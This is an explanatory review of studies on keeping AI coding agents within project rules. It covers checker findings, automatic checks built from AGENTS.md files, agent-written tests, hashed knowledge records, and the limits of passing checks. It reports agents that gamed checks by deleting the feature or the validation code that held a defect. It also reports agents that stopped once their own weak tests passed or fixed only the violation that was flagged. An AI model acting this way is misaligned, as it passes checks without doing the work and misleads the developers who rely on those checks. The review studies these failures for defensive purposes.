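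Import rules missed other problems because they can check only imports, file names and folders. A separate review by a language model found nearly identical code in three places and the same parameters repeated at every level of the application. Böckeler had already seen the effect of that repetition when one change to the date selector touched more than 40 files.

### Controlled comparisons

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured the effect of checks directly. The study planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests (proposed changes) to ten open-source projects. Many broke project rules that the code did not reveal. Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times alone and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but not the fix. The overall rates below count only repairs that compile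 and keep the new feature. The figures for architecture rules, which cover required tests as well as imports, also count repairs that do not compile.

| Model | All defects repaired, alone | All defects repaired, with findings | Architecture rules, alone | Architecture rules, with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 5 of 45 | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 19 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
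| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 13 of 45 | 45 of 45 |

When the defect was visible in the code, such as a renamed function with old calls left behind, the unaided models repaired it in 44 of 45 runs. They evidently could make most of the repairs but lacked the rules. Sonnet with findings repaired the defect in twice as many runs as Fable alone, at about a fifth of the cost.

These gains are probably larger than most teams should expect. CodeAssure already had each project's rules, including the types of rule that Wynter broke, so the experiment shows what happens when somebody has encoded every relevant rule. Nine free tools with standard settings found only 8 of the 31 defects. The agents that were given findings also had different instructions and could take a second session. Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure.

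Agents sometimes removed a defect by deleting the feature that contained it. Working alone, Fable did this in 44 of 125 runs. With CodeAssure's findings it did this in 17, and in none when the checker also reported deleted files. The deleted-file check did not cover deletions inside a file, however. In two Python pull requests, agents satisfied an import rule by deleting validation code instead of moving it. The agent in the login example could likewise have passed the import check by deleting the reporting job's new code.

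*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tested automatic checks on ordinary bug fixes. Its system converts the rules in an AGENTS.md file into programs. If the file forbids a command, for instance, the program blocks it and tells the agent what to do instead. GPT-5.2 attempted 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks under three conditions.

| What the agent had | Final patches that broke no checked rule | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
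| The context file | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| The file and a second model's reviews | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| The file and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The first column favours the checks, because the same programs gave the feedback and scored the result. In a sample of reported violations, human annotators also judged about one in six to be false alarms. The second column is better evidence because it uses the benchmark's own tests. With the checks, the agent solved 22 tasks that it failed with the file alone, and failed 9 that it had solved, a modest but statistically significant improvement. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain this, since the agent with a reviewing model could also revise its work up to five times and did not improve.

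### When the agent writes the tests

An agent that writes both the code and its test may make the same mistake in both. On the login task, the agent might write a test that uses a refresh token twice and requires the second use to fail. The test passes, and the suite now enforces the behaviour that breaks the kiosks. If a developer later restores the thirty-second allowance, this test will fail, and another agent may remove the allowance again.

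*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this kind of repetition hides a fault. Five models wrote tests for faulty solutions to short Python problems. Tests based only on the problem description exposed the fault in about 25% of cases, compared with about 14% when the model wrote its tests in the same session as the faulty code. Showing a model both the description and the code was barely better than showing it the code alone, which suggests that the models mostly followed the code.

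*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests from buggy code, only about 3% of the tests failed on the bug and passed on the corrected version. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that coverage, the share of code that the tests run, was only weakly related to finding bugs when the tests came from buggy code, so running more of the code does not solve the problem.

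Writing tests before the code should therefore help when the description is right. It would not help the kiosks, because the developer asked for single-use tokens, and a test based on that request would pass only if the code rejected every resend.

Writing new tests also seems to have little effect on how many issues agents resolve. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions about writing tests for four models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files by default but did so on nearly every task when told to. It solved 359 tasks either way, gaining 27 and losing 27 others. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 304 tasks when told not to write tests, down from 317, and used 49% fewer input tokens. The number of tasks solved didn't change significantly for any of the four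 models, though a loss of up to six percentage points for Kimi remains plausible. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests.

One reason may be that agents use these test files largely to see what a program does. On solved tasks where it wrote new test files, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 statements that print a value and five that check one. An agent that examines a printed value can correct a wrong guess, but printing a value can't make a test fail.

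Imperfect tests can still be useful as part of a more structured process. *REAgent* (2026) describes a method that refines its tests over several rounds and reports better results on repair tasks, even though many of the tests were wrong.

### Attaching checked knowledge to code

Gao proposes a way to make policies such as the VIP discount harder to miss. A developer attaches a record to the function that states the policy in words, lists its conditions, names the related data and web address, and gives the command for a test that supports it. Software can then pass the record to an agent whose task involves that function. The record is valid only under two conditions:

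valid = fresh and supported

The record is fresh if the function, the stated policy, the conditions and the test command have not changed since the last validation. The software detects changes by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text. The record is supported if it has at least one runnable test and all its runnable tests pass.

Gao wrote 17 of these records for three small Python libraries and tested them on 26 planned changes, 11 of which had tests attached to the affected code. Given the full records, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model named exactly the right tests for 9 of those 11 changes. With the test commands hidden, it did so for 1. Given plain written rules containing the same information as the full records, it did so for all 11. Having the test commands therefore helped the model in either format.

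The records add a warning when they may be out of date. They detected all 50 deliberate changes to the code, policy or test command and raised no false alarms on 17 unrelated edits. The plain rules detected none of the changes, but they had no way to do so, whereas the hashes in the records are designed to detect changed text. Gao did not test whether agents with these records produce more correct changes.

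A fresh record can still be wrong. If the sales team raises the threshold from 100 to 150 and nobody edits the code, the hashes don't change, so the record still counts as fresh. The test in Gao's example is described as checking the discount rate, so it could also pass without checking the threshold.

### What a passing check can hide

A check covers only what somebody anticipated, and an agent may treat the check's findings as complete. One of Wynter's pull requests added a required argument to a shared function but left four calls without it. CodeAssure reported one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had repaired the whole defect in every run without the checker. Sonnet and Fable avoided the problem by giving the argument a default value. Wynter suggests telling agents to look for related faults that the checker didn't report.

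Passing tests can be misleading in the same way. Böckeler's tests ran every statement in one file. She then used mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to code and checks whether any test fails, and thirteen changes to that file went undetected. The file had no tests of its own, and its coverage came from a broad test that ran the code without checking the results closely. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents tend to submit work once their own tests pass, so a weak suite can miss a mistake and also lead the agent to stop looking for it.

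An import check can also create false confidence if it skips part of the project, so the repair system described in *ArchGuard-APR* (2026) can reject a report when some modules belong to no declared component. The system can test whether code follows the declared structure, but people have to decide whether that structure is right. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a survey of 395 developers in which architecture documents were mostly incomplete and outdated, and teams seldom checked code against them.

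Checks also need maintenance, and a mistake in a check can be harder to ignore than one in a document. Agents tend to follow outdated standards, and an outdated check may block the correct change. Sharma chose to interpret unclear rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing packages) blocks three alternatives throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule for one folder. Developers can add exceptions once they recognise that the rule is wrong.

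Checks that never fail are harder to judge. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Böckeler asks whether they indicate good code or poor detection. A team can find out by deliberately breaking the rule a check enforces. For the kiosks, it could remove the thirty-second allowance and confirm that the new test fails. The test's error message should also name the partner company and the login team, so that somebody knows whom to ask before deleting the test once the kiosks are gone.
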